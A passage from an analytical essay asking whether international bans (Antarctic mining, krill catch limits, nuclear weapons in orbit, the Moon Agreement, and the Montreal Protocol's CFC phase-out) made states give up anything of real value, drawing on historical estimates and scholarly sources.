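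The mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until 2048, the parties can change it only if all the consultative parties agree. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any consultative party can call a conference to review it. An amendment then needs the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. To take effect, it needs ratification by three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26 of those states. The parties also can't lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force. If an amendment passes but doesn't take effect within three years, any party may announce its withdrawal from the protocol and leave two years later.

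The exit that the United States won is therefore narrow. A government that wants to mine must first persuade a conference to adopt an amendment, and even then it couldn't leave by this route before about 2053. But the United States would have had no reason to fight over the terms of exit if it had expected nothing from Antarctic minerals, so its demand suggests that it thought they might be valuable someday.

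Discounting could make that value look small in 1991. Suppose an official was certain that Antarctic oil would yield a profit of $10 billion in 2048. At the 10 per cent rate in the oil-field model, that profit was worth 10 billion ÷ 1.1⁵⁷, or about $44 million, in 1991. At 5 per cent it was worth about $620 million. A real official would also have had to multiply either figure by the probability that anyone would find the oil. The promise costs more to keep as 2048 approaches, because the profit is discounted over fewer years. By 2038 the $10 billion would be worth about $3.9 billion at the 10 per cent rate.

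The ban has survived one period of high oil prices, but it was a weak test. For most of 2011 to 2014, oil cost about $100 a barrel or more, over three times the 1988 price after adjusting for inflation. On paper, this was enough to make the 4-billion-barrel field profitable. But nobody had found such a field, and investors would have needed prices to stay high for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that the cost of developing new sources of oil tends to rise with the oil price.

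Russia has shown the most visible interest in what lies under the seabed. Its state geologists have carried out seismic surveys around Antarctica for years, and in 2020 the state company Rosgeologia put the potential oil and gas there at about 70 billion tonnes, a figure that doesn't refer to any proven field. Russia has told other governments that the surveys are scientific, and the protocol allows scientific research. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment warned that nobody could make a meaningful estimate without exploratory drilling, and that countries might prospect under the guise of research. The surveys could be a breach of the ban or a cheap way of keeping an option open, but they don't show that Russia is giving up a profitable oil field today.

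### Krill, which ships are already catching

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. Companies process them into fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) recounts that growing commercial interest in Antarctic fishing led the treaty parties to agree on a separate convention, which took effect on 7 April 1982. The commission that runs it, CCAMLR, has 27 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new measure.

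The commission caps the krill catch at 620,000 tonnes a year. For decades the fleets gave up nothing under this cap, because they never caught that much. *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that they first reached it in 2025, after Norway and China had expanded their fleets. They reached it again on 12 August 2026, and the fishery closed more than three months before the end of the season, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026). State support, especially from China, has helped pay for the expansion. This makes it hard to know how profitable krill fishing would be without support, but it shows that some governments want more krill fishing.

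When the cap began to limit the krill catch, Norway tried to raise it. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that Norway's proposal to allow nearly 1.2 million tonnes a year failed in October 2025. The fishing industry can argue for a higher cap because the current one is, according to The Fish Site, about 11 per cent of the commission's precautionary limit and less than 1 per cent of the estimated stock. Critics reply that the ships crowd into a few places where other animals feed. Rules that spread the catch over a wider area lapsed in late 2024, after China and Russia blocked their renewal.

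The disputes over catches and reserves are connected. In 2017, Chile and Argentina proposed a marine reserve around the western Antarctic Peninsula. The head of Aker BioMarine, a Norwegian krill company, told De Augustinis that China refused the reserve in 2025 because other members wouldn't accept the larger catch.

The commission's October 2026 meeting again ended without new reserves or revised krill rules. It was the tenth year in a row without a new reserve, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026). The commission promised a system of reserves in 2009 but has only two so far, as Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. However, China proposed a reserve of its own in 2026, after a decade of blocking others alongside Russia, according to Walters' *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026). Members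 also agreed to hold another round of talks before the 2027 meeting.

### How much the contrast shows

The sceptic's claim fits this history well. In 1991 governments agreed not to mine minerals that nobody had found. Many of the same governments, also deciding by consensus, have failed for the past decade to agree on new limits in waters where ships already make money.

Worsening relations between states could explain part of the deadlock. In 2016 the commission's members, including China and Russia, agreed on a large reserve in the Ross Sea. The Lowy Institute's *Fundamental governing principle Antarctic Treaty System under threat* blames those two countries for a more combative style since then. But hostility between blocs can't explain why Norway, a NATO member, sides with China in wanting a larger catch. The value of krill explains Russia's objections less well than it explains Norway's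 and China's positions, because theirs are the fleets that have been growing.

Consensus voting makes the comparison harder to interpret, because when members disagreed, the outcome depended on the existing rules, regardless of what the activity was worth. Disagreement blocked both a larger catch and new reserves. The rules that spread out the catch lapsed because they needed renewal, while the cap stayed because it had no expiry date.

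The consensus rule also protects the mining ban. A state that came to want Antarctic oil badly couldn't vote the ban away while others objected, so the ban's survival is weak evidence that every party still thinks it is giving up little. But consensus can't explain why the parties adopted the ban in 1991, because any consultative party could have blocked it. The low value of the minerals therefore better explains why the parties adopted the ban than why it has lasted.

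The krill cap is also evidence against the claim. In 2025 and 2026 it stopped ships that could have kept fishing for months, and governments that had argued for a larger catch still accepted the closure. Compliance was probably easy to check, since only about 11 krill ships operated in 2026. Two seasons are too few to show the restraint will last, but the cap now costs member states something every year, which the mining ban may never have done.

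## What did states give up in outer space?

The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty copied the Antarctic bans for the moon but wrote a much narrower rule for orbit around the Earth. There, Article IV forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, according to the summary in *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that a missile with a nuclear warhead may still pass through space on its way to a target. Conventional weapons in orbit are also legal, as are spy satellites, which both superpowers were already using when they signed.

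States gave up very little by banning military bases on the moon. In 1959 the US Air Force studied the effects of exploding a nuclear weapon there. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) reports that the researchers expected scientific data and an impressive display of American power, but the idea found little support in the Eisenhower administration. Technical limits, tight budgets and public opinion also stopped the military's plans for moon bases. No one had reached the moon when the treaty opened for signature in January 1967. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a better test of what states gave up, because both superpowers could have put them there.

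### What a bomb in orbit was worth

*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* assessed Soviet options three months before the United Nations called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In this secret study, dated 15 July 1963 and later published by the State Department, American intelligence agencies reported no evidence that Soviet leaders were seriously considering an orbital force. But they thought the Soviet Union could orbit one or a few nuclear weapons at any time, for about $50 million each.

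A few orbital weapons would have had negligible military value. A reliable force of five to ten would have cost about $1 billion to set up and another $0.5–1 billion a year to maintain. The annual maintenance alone would have equalled 8–17 per cent of the $6–6.5 billion a year the Soviet Union was then spending on all its long-range bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines, not counting research.

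Ground-based missiles could deliver nuclear warheads better than satellites could. A bomb that exploded in orbit would cause almost no blast or fallout on the ground, so a satellite had to bring its warhead down first. The equipment for this added weight, and the same rocket could deliver an equal or larger warhead as an ordinary missile. The missile would also be more accurate. The agencies expected only half of the orbital warheads to land within 5–10 nautical miles of their targets. Satellites in low orbits would also need replacing after a week to several months.

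The agencies judged that, until at least 1970, orbital weapons would react more slowly than missiles, break down more often and be easier to attack. Keeping 10–25 large weapons in orbit for five years would have cost more than five times as much as keeping the same number of missiles in hardened silos. A force good enough for a surprise attack on military targets would have needed 80–200 weapons in orbit and cost $4–12 billion a year, up to about twice what the Soviet Union spent on all its existing long-range forces.

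The permitted alternative was cheaper and more effective, so even without a treaty, the Soviet Union would have been worse off militarily if it had built the forbidden weapon.

The July 1963 estimate did give a political reason to orbit a bomb. The Cuban missile crisis had made the Soviet Union look weak, and a bomb passing overhead might frighten people more than missiles in distant silos. It might also provoke the United States into a large military space programme. The agencies put the chance of a Soviet launch in 1963 or 1964 at less than even, but they did not dismiss it.

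These were American guesses about Soviet choices, with costs based partly on American experience, and the agencies warned that it was "extremely hazardous" to predict Soviet decisions years ahead. But American officials also thought that putting such weapons in orbit made little sense for the United States. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that it was "just not a rational military strategy". He was speaking as part of a campaign to present the American space programme as peaceful, so the secret estimate is better evidence than the speech.

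Some experts saw more value in orbital weapons. Buono writes that Thomas Schelling, a leading arms control theorist, called the public outcry against them "intellectual laziness". Schelling thought the weapons might make Soviet leaders less confident of getting away with a surprise attack, but he didn't expect them to replace missiles, submarines or bombers. By 1963, American missile submarines already provided much of the same deterrent against a surprise attack.

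### How the ban came about

In the late 1950s Western governments proposed keeping weapons out of space under international inspection, and the Soviet Union refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Outer Space Treaty*. Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1962. A committee of American officials advised President Kennedy to oppose it because it lacked inspection, though some of them also worried that inspectors would learn too much about American spy satellites. Kennedy wasn't satisfied, and in a memo that July he asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects" (quoted in Porteous, 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*).

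In October 1962 Kennedy approved the idea of a joint declaration, which each side would check with its own satellites and radars. On 17 October, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officials answered that the United States would also have to give up its military bases in Europe and Asia.

A year later the Soviet position had changed. In August 1963 the two countries signed the test ban, which covered space as well as the atmosphere. The Soviet Union had also stopped objecting to American spy satellites, partly because its own were becoming useful. In September a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States wouldn't insist on it, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly offered a ban. On 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which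 called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off celestial bodies. The resolution wasn't legally binding, but Article IV of the 1967 treaty reused its language.

Dropping inspection removed one obstacle, but there must have been others, since Kennedy had been willing to do without inspection a year earlier. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments wanted agreements that would make war less likely, and a ban on a weapon neither needed was one of the easiest to reach.

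Because the weapon had little value, states could also do without inspection more safely. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the United States couldn't tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* quotes the Johnson administration's answer that a single weapon in space would not upset the balance and a large programme would be very hard to hide. The administration could tolerate a small amount of cheating because the cheat would gain so little. The treaty lets parties visit one another's installations on the moon, where there were none at the time, but gives them no right to inspect satellites.

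### Weapons that governments wanted to keep possible

The Joint Chiefs had opposed the ban in 1962. They thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, and that the Soviet Union could develop them in secret while the United States kept its word. They also wanted to keep the option of placing nuclear-armed defences in orbit. The Space Review says these were to be missile defences, while the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting of 8 October 1963 mentions anti-satellite weapons.

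The United States had suggested that the ban refer to "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons", apparently because defence officials hoped the vaguer term would leave a loophole. At the October meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that everyone would take the term to include all nuclear weapons, and that the United States shouldn't join the arrangement if it meant anything else. The Joint Chiefs' representative gave way. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department admitted that nobody had a clear idea why they needed to keep the interpretation open. American negotiators had done much the same over peaceful nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

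The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, written by a committee of officials from several departments, recommended that the United States keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit as long as the Soviet Union did. It also recommended that the government consider deploying any new orbital weapon that promised to "alter the military situation radically in our favor", provided that no binding agreement prohibited this. The committee didn't foresee any such weapon. The United States gave up this option when it signed a binding treaty in 1967, though it could regain the option by withdrawing on a year's notice.

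The same committee wanted the United States to remain free to put non-nuclear weapons in orbit for use against missiles and satellites, and the 1967 treaty doesn't restrict them. The selection effect applies here too, since the parties banned the orbital weapons they expected to be least valuable and left out those American planners thought they might want.

The Soviet Union, meanwhile, spent money on a weapon very close to the forbidden one. Its fractional orbital bombardment system put a warhead on an orbital path and brought it down before it completed a circuit of the Earth. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs 600–1,200 miles, and American radars could typically give about fifteen minutes' warning of one. The Soviet weapon could fly as low as 125 miles and approach from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north. Buono counts three Soviet programmes of this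 kind, the first starting in 1961. In 1965 the Soviet Union dropped two of them in favour of a 180-ton missile with a warhead of two to three megatons. It tested the system successfully two days before its ambassador signed the treaty.

These programmes show that Soviet leaders saw military value in sending weapons through orbit to a target, but not that they wanted to keep bombs circling the Earth. A fractional-orbit missile can wait on the ground until a war starts, which avoids most of the expense and unreliability of keeping a weapon in space. The missile gave the Soviet Union another substitute for the forbidden weapon, as long as the other parties accepted that the treaty allowed it.

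In November 1967, weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the Soviet tests and said they didn't breach it because they had carried no warhead, the vehicle had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty didn't ban developing weapons. Some State Department officials objected privately that nothing in the treaty limits the ban to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The department later argued that even a test with a live warhead would have been legal, because the treaty was meant for weapons that stay in orbit. The Space Review attributes this generous reading largely to the administration's need for Soviet help in completing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

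Because McNamara did not call the tests a breach, the Soviet Union never had to choose between the treaty and a missile it was close to deploying. Its choice would have been good evidence of how much a state would give up to keep the treaty.

The treaty may have stopped one American project. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning a nuclear-armed missile defence in orbit, and the State Department concluded internally that such a system would violate the treaty. If the report was accurate, part of the American government wanted a weapon the treaty forbade. It's hard to say how strongly, since the plan was at an early stage and might have been abandoned because of its cost alone.

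Many scholars regard the treaty as "low-hanging fruit", easy to agree on because weapons in space were difficult to build and missiles on Earth were cheaper. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0. Buono thinks this view leaves out the lawyers, campaigners and developing countries who wanted to keep war out of space and shaped the treaty's terms. Their influence helps explain why governments wanted a treaty at all, but it isn't evidence that either superpower gave up a weapon it would otherwise have deployed.

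### The moon treaty that the space powers refused

States do not always readily promise to give up things that are worth nothing at the time, as the Moon Agreement shows. When the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1979, nobody was mining the moon, and the last astronauts had left seven years earlier. The agreement declared the moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promised to set up an international system to manage mining and share the benefits once mining was about to become feasible. It took effect in 1984, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China all stayed out, and it still has fewer than twenty parties. According to Buono, it failed because both superpowers insisted on their right to exploit the resources of the moon and other celestial bodies.

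The refusal suggests that governments consider what an activity might be worth in the future, even when it is worth nothing now. A government that thinks its companies may mine the moon in fifty years gives something up today if it promises to share the proceeds. However, many governments made a stricter promise when they banned Antarctic mining in 1991.

The agreements differ in what the parties got in return. The Antarctic ban protected the continent from damage such as oil spills, and the ban on bombs in orbit protected each superpower from the other's bombs. The Moon Agreement gave the space powers very little protection, because their rivals weren't about to start mining either. Even a small expected loss can defeat an agreement if a party gets less than that in return.

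A party could leave the Moon Agreement on a year's notice, so fear of being trapped doesn't explain why states refused to join. They probably refused partly on principle. American opponents disliked the idea of sharing what private companies had earned, and governments were arguing about the same idea in talks on seabed mining. The refusal therefore doesn't prove that governments expected lunar minerals to be very valuable. We would need their forecasts from the time to show that.

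Since then, some states have made their own rules in favour of mining. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from acquiring the moon by claiming, using or occupying it, but it doesn't mention extracted minerals. An American law of 2015 lets US companies own the resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles for exploring the moon that more than fifty countries have signed since 2020, state that extraction isn't in itself a claim to territory. Competition over good sites could also make Article II harder to uphold. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered faster work on a nuclear reactor for the moon and warned that the first country to build one there could declare a keep-out zone.

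### Weapons in orbit today

Governments have made much less progress on restricting the space weapons that the 1967 treaty did not ban. West and Doucet (2022) conclude in *A Security Regime for Outer Space* that more than forty years of UN efforts at arms control in space have largely failed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences in space, but the United States left it in 2002. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth, but China and Russia voted against a UN resolution asking every country to do the same. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that the American promise is also easy to reverse because Congress hasn't made it law.

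On 14 September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that the air force secretary, Troy Meink, gave no details of how they work. Article IV permits them unless they are weapons of mass destruction. The United States also plans a missile defence system, Golden Dome, that could require thousands of interceptors in orbit (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). That constellation doesn't exist yet, but American planners in 1963 wanted to keep non-nuclear interceptors like these possible.

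The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit now faces a harder test, because such a weapon could be used to destroy satellites. The 1963 estimate compared orbital bombs with missiles as ways of hitting targets on the ground. Since 2024, the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. In July 1962, an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026) cites a European Space Agency estimate that about 15,800 satellites are working today. Most satellites fly in low orbits, and Porteous notes that commercial operators have moved away from expensive protection against radiation. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) reports a warning from the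 US Defense Intelligence Agency that the Russian weapon could suddenly disable thousands of satellites.

Russia has military reasons to want this ability. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that the Soviet Union and then Russia planned to destroy American satellites in a nuclear war, to keep their nuclear deterrent credible. The treaty forbids such a weapon but permits Golden Dome, which would make the weapon more useful by putting thousands of interceptors within reach of a single blast. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns* (2026) compares the danger facing large constellations to the loss of Telstar 1, a communications satellite, after the 1962 test.

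Russia still has ground-launched missiles that could substitute for a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Starfish Prime warhead went up on a rocket from a Pacific island, and the Outer Space Treaty doesn't stop Russia from keeping missiles that could do the same. The treaty therefore denies Russia only the extra advantage of having the weapon in orbit already. An orbiting weapon might strike with less warning, and it could frighten other governments in peacetime, as American agencies had suggested in 1963. Using either weapon would break the 1963 test ban, and the radiation would also damage Russia's own satellites and those of its partner China.

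In November 2026 German media reported that Russia had assembled a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, several years earlier and could launch it as soon as December. Western intelligence services agree that a launch is possible in 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026). Russia dismissed the reports as propaganda and said it strictly observes the 1967 treaty. But in April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, while China abstained. Cotterell wrote on 30 November that no country was known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

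A Russian launch would be strong evidence for the sceptic, because the ban would have lasted almost sixty years while the forbidden weapon was worth little, and failed once the weapon became more valuable. If Russia doesn't launch, that will be harder to interpret, because Russia might fear how other states would respond, find its ground-based missiles good enough, or never have built the weapon. Russia could also launch the satellite and deny that it carries a bomb. Other governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence when deciding whether to respond.

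## Was ending CFCs cheap from the start, or did the Montreal Protocol make it cheap?

Companies were already earning billions of dollars from CFCs when governments agreed to restrict them, so the Montreal Protocol is a harder test of the sceptic's claim than the bans on Antarctic mining and orbital bombs. CFCs are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they evaporate at low temperatures, so they make excellent coolants. Refrigerator makers adopted them around 1930 because earlier coolants were toxic or flammable. Other industries later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foams, and to clean circuit boards.

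CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs break apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last a century or more, which makes the damage slow to reverse.

### What American officials expected to pay

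*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) compares what the United States expected from the Montreal Protocol with what it expected from the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases. The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Expected cost to the US ($ billion) | Expected benefit to the US ($ billion) |
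|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | 21 | 3,575 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 21 | 1,373 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) | 325 | 12 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 325 | about 0 |

The $21 billion is an estimate of forgone value, meaning how much worse the permitted alternatives were than CFCs. But CFCs also harmed the country that used them. Net forgone value subtracts the harm a party expects to suffer from an activity. For the United States acting alone, that harm was $1,373 billion, so the net forgone value was about −$1,352 billion. On these figures, the United States would gain by giving up CFCs even if nobody else did.

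The benefits depend on how officials valued deaths in the distant future. They projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 and discounted them at a low rate. A higher rate would reduce the benefits, but acting alone would still be worthwhile unless they fell by a factor of about 65.

The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. The EPA expected the ozone layer to be 10.4 per cent thinner by 2050 if the United States acted alone, compared with 15.7 per cent if nobody acted. By 2100 it expected almost no difference (49 per cent against 50), because other countries' emissions would have grown.

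Kyoto looked like a bad deal for the United States, and in 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or set no limits for developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimate in 2000, so it can't have influenced that vote. Forecasts also varied widely. The Clinton administration predicted that Kyoto would add $70–110 a year to an average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household.

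Sunstein concludes that national costs and benefits largely explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol struggled. But countries don't always act when the benefits to them exceed the costs. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when pump sprays and other cheap alternatives were available. In 1980 the EPA proposed freezing the other uses, and industry blocked it. Congress didn't restrict those uses until 1990, three years after the Montreal Protocol.

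### Would countries have made the cuts anyway?

In Barrett's 1994 model, many countries sign an agreement only when it achieves little. He suggested that the Montreal Protocol was such an agreement, concluding that it "may not have increased global net benefits substantially" (quoted in Swanson and Mason, 2002, *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*). Downs and colleagues also thought the protocol shallow.

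Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, found that the CFC cuts countries made in the late 1980s fit the pattern expected if each country did what suited it best, given what the others were doing. In an earlier analysis, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, they reported that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences between countries' cuts.

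Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record, and that they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had these figures to go on, so a test of how governments reacted to one another should use them. This is a fair defence of a test of what governments believed, but it does less to show that countries cut emissions without a treaty, because some of the estimated cuts may not have happened.

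Better data wouldn't settle the question either. Some countries may have cut early because they expected a treaty to require it. The first cuts were also the easiest, and a country willing to stop using CFCs in spray cans may not be willing to stop using them in refrigerators. At most, the finding shows that the treaty's first targets were modest.

*Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) studied which countries ratified the protocol and rejected the idea that some stayed out to benefit from other countries' cuts without making their own. That result is consistent with a treaty that cost little, but also with one that made staying out expensive.

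Swanson and Mason tried to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, using data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988. They found that CFC production rose with a country's income up to about $16,000 per person, then fell. Because few countries were that rich, Swanson and Mason projected that world production would have tripled over fifty years. Longden (2014) found no such turning point after correcting for bias and for differences in countries' policies. This undermines the projection, but it doesn't support the view that countries would have given up CFCs on their own as they got richer.

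### Substitutes that weren't ready

In 1979 two groups of American experts studied how far the United States could cut its CFC use at any price. The Rand Corporation put the limit at 25 per cent, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50 per cent. Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy, describes both studies in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology). Eight years later the United States signed a treaty that required it to cut its use by half, after it had already taken the easiest step by banning most CFC sprays.

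Chemists knew roughly which molecules might replace CFCs. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common coolant, with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which does almost none. But companies still had to test most of the candidates for toxicity, find ways to make them cheaply in bulk and redesign equipment to use them.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Manufacturers stopped this research around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that governments would make anyone buy them.

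DuPont had long fought regulation, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the link between CFCs and ozone was "purely speculative". But in 1986 it revived its research and endorsed international limits on the growth of CFC emissions. Its motives are still unclear. Scientists had announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont cared about its public image. It may also have hoped to sell substitutes in markets where its rivals had none. It was risking little, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

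European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes. The comparison group was air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before the treaty was signed in 1987. Afterwards, these patents rose by almost 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles by more than 500 per cent. Many documents mention several substitutes, and a second method that counts each document once gives smaller increases, of about 135 and 180 per cent.

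Dugoua found that patenting of CFC substitutes rose gradually after the Montreal Protocol was signed. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them in the months after the signing, before their rivals could. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before.

It is harder to show that the treaty caused the rise in patents on CFC substitutes. In March 1988 scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, and governments might then have passed national laws even without a treaty. Dugoua found that patents also rose sharply for substitutes with purely industrial uses, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but companies may still have been preparing for national laws.

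Some of the best alternatives to CFCs came from companies that used them. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical companies warned would be especially difficult to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could replace it, and other firms redesigned their processes to avoid cleaning the boards. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Meanwhile, refrigeration and air-conditioning firms waited for alternatives from the chemical industry, and their use of ozone-depleting substances rose until about 1990. C2ES (2015) estimates that recycling, lower emissions and methods that needed no similar chemical replaced up to 85 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

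The treaty also helped spread these solutions. In 1988 its parties set up a technology panel, staffed mostly by engineers from companies that used CFCs. Firms usually have no reason to help regulators restrict them, but these firms already had to halve their CFC use, and the panel gave them access to better expertise than even the largest could assemble alone. The engineers worked in separate groups on coolants, solvents, foams and sprays. They repeatedly found that companies could cut CFC use further and faster than people had thought, and their estimates usually proved right or slightly too cautious.

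### What the phase-out cost

Before the treaty, forecasters expected limits on CFCs to be expensive. One 1983 forecast, which Dugoua cites, was that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500–1,000 per cent.

In 1992, with the phase-out under way, the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* estimated its cost at about $2 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide. The estimate assumed that substitutes would cost two to three times as much as CFCs, which sold for $2,250 a tonne. For a refrigerator containing a kilogram of CFCs, the new chemicals would have added only $2.25–4.50 to the cost, though the manufacturer also had to redesign it. Opponents predicted much higher costs. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* forecast $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration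 and air conditioning alone. Cars accounted for the largest share.

Accounts differ on what Americans finally paid. Sunstein writes that innovation made the cost even lower than the EPA expected, while Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* finds that it was close to the EPA's estimates, with little economic disruption. If Resources is right, the phase-out cost less than industry had predicted and about as much as the officials who supported the treaty had predicted. In that case, the American government knew roughly what it was giving up, and the sceptic can fairly call the promise cheap for the United States.

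Costs also changed as countries gained experience. *Technology and learning in a global MAC curve* (2015) examines projects to phase out ozone-depleting substances in countries including China, Brazil and India. The average cost of eliminating a given amount of these substances fell at first, as companies adapted existing technologies, and later rose. The cost of a particular technology tended to fall with each reuse.

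### Rules that kept cost and temptation low

The negotiators didn't have to know in 1987 how far cuts could eventually go. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, which UNEP quotes in a report on the treaty's first reviews, requires the parties to reassess their limits at least every four years from 1990, after hearing from expert panels. They can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote binds every party. In the Antarctic krill commission, by contrast, a single member can block a new limit.

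The schedules gave companies time to adapt. The year before the treaty, a workshop had concluded that the cost of switching would depend partly on how much time firms had and how clear the signals were (UNEP, 1986). The parties also exempted some uses that had no good substitute yet, such as asthma inhalers, so those uses didn't delay the phase-out of the others.

Poorer countries needed money as well as time. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90 per cent of its CFCs. Many poorer countries also expected to benefit less, since skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund is still running, with a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026.

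These payments lowered the cost for poorer countries by shifting it to rich ones. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the payments changed the main problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for poorer countries' cuts. Barrett's later work gives more of the credit for wide membership to trade restrictions. The treaty bans parties from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and parties also threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

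Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe a threat to impose one. The Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because its parties feared that CFC production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. A trade ban protected both their cuts and their industries. The parties never had to ban goods made with CFCs, as one would expect if the threat worked.

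In the mid-1990s Russia said it would miss its deadline, and the other parties hinted at trade restrictions. Barrett credits the threat with getting Russia to comply. But foreign donors also paid to close Russian CFC plants, so it's hard to tell how much the threat achieved.

The trade rules weaken Barrett's original suggestion that the treaty did little. If countries would have given up CFCs anyway, negotiators had little reason to threaten those that stayed out. The rules also complicate Sunstein's comparison, because Kyoto was expensive and also lacked trade penalties. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that tighter emission limits alone wouldn't fix Kyoto, because a climate treaty has to enforce both membership and compliance. But trade restrictions are much harder to use for greenhouse gases, because making almost any product emits them.

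Sunstein expected most of Kyoto's European members to miss their targets, but the countries that stayed in the protocol met theirs, some by buying emission permits. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because Russia's emissions had already fallen 30 per cent below its limit when it accepted the target, the United States never ratified, and Canada withdrew when its emissions were far above its target.

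### Illegal CFC-11 and the next set of chemicals

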